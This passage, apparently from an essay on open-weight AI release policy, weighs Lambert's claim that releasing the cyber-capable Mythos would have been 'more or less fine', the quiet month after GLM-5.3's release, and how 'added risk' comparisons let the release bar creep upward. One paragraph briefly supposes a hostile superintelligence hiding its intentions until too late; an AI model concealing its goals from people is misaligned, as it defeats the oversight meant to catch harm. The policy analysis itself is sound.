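Shortly before Black October, Lambert argued that fears about Mythos were wrong. By then the GLM-5.3 weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. He even claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have accelerated existing trouble rather than created a new class of risk. He considered this a test that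 critics of open models were about to fail, because they had in effect predicted unprecedented harm.

In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert granted that the danger to computer systems was far more tangible than the hypothetical risks people had raised about GPT-4.

Lambert's critics replied that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster, so he looked for examples. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", which supports Lambert's charge that the community had predicted one. Lambert also quoted Anthropic, which wrote that the fallout from the spread of such skills "could be severe". This supports his charge less well, because a severe outcome is compatible with the acceleration that he himself expected.

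On 30 October, after the disclosures, he wrote that he largely stood by the earlier post but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had described a new period of instability in reasonable terms, though he still thinks people are good at muddling through.

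Black October was not a strong reason for Lambert to change his mind about open models, since nobody has shown that one was involved. One weakness in his original argument, which doesn't depend on Black October, is that the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is poor evidence about what would have followed an accidental release of Mythos in April. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months by late August, but an April release would have given attackers the model before those repairs were done. We can't tell from the quiet month whether the repairs are why little happened, which would support Anthropic's case for a head start, or whether they made no difference, which would support Lambert's.

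"Little public evidence" of harm is also a weak signal because GLM-5.3 leaves no records with its developer when attackers run it on their own server. Attackers have no reason to announce that they used it, and investigators may not be able to tell which model wrote a piece of code. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a model that needs a large server. However, attacks that crippled public infrastructure would have been visible whatever software the attackers used, and the most alarming predictions were about harm on that scale.

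Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reaches a conclusion close to Lambert's by asking which dangers society has to prevent in advance. A hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond, so waiting for evidence would be foolish. Criminal hacking with open models would do billions of dollars of damage, but people would see it happening and could respond then. This is a reasonable way to rank the two dangers, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because the obvious response to a harmful model, withdrawing it, is impossible once its weights are public.

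### Added risk and the falling bar

Developers who publish weights often judge a model by its added risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models already allow. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it published gpt-oss in 2025. It studied the worst that someone could do with the model and found that gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's o3, which it had rated under its "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk. It also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability compared with the open models of the time, but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

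For any single decision, the reasoning is sound. Withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is a free download. The trouble comes when several developers reason this way in turn. Suppose each will publish a model only if it scores no more than five points above the best open one on a test of dangerous skill (the scores are invented):

| Model | Score | Points above the best open model | Points above the starting level |
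|---|---|---|---|
| Existing open model | 50 | – | – |
| Release A | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Release B | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Release C | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Release D | 66 | 4 | 16 |

All four releases pass. Release D would have failed if it had come first, and nobody ever decided that 16 extra points were acceptable.

A developer who ignores the rule raises the capability level that others can release while following it. GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, the best open model in Z.ai's comparison, so a five-point rule would have blocked its release. Once its weights were public, another developer could publish an equally capable model and accurately report no added risk over existing open models. Closed developers can use the same argument to relax their safeguards for any skill that GLM-5.3 has, which is Uren's position applied to one skill at a time.

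The result also depends on which existing models GLM-5.3 is compared with. Kumari points out that CAISI's comparison included American models available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 adds nothing to a baseline that includes those stronger models, but it adds a great deal to what an unvetted person could already use.

A distilled student weaker than its teacher doesn't raise the best open score, so a test of added risk based only on scores would pass it. But if the student runs on a gaming card, it could still make the skill available to many more people. A developer would need to compare the student with the best model that runs on the same hardware.

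A fixed limit keeps the standard for release from loosening, and OpenAI's study had one, since it compared gpt-oss with o3 and the "High" threshold as well as with other open models. But a fixed limit binds only the developers who accept it. Once someone else has published a model above the limit, a developer who keeps to it withholds a model that would have added little risk and that defenders could have used. Anthropic's proposal that governments independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, would at least mean that the testing is done by someone who isn't also deciding whether to launch a product.
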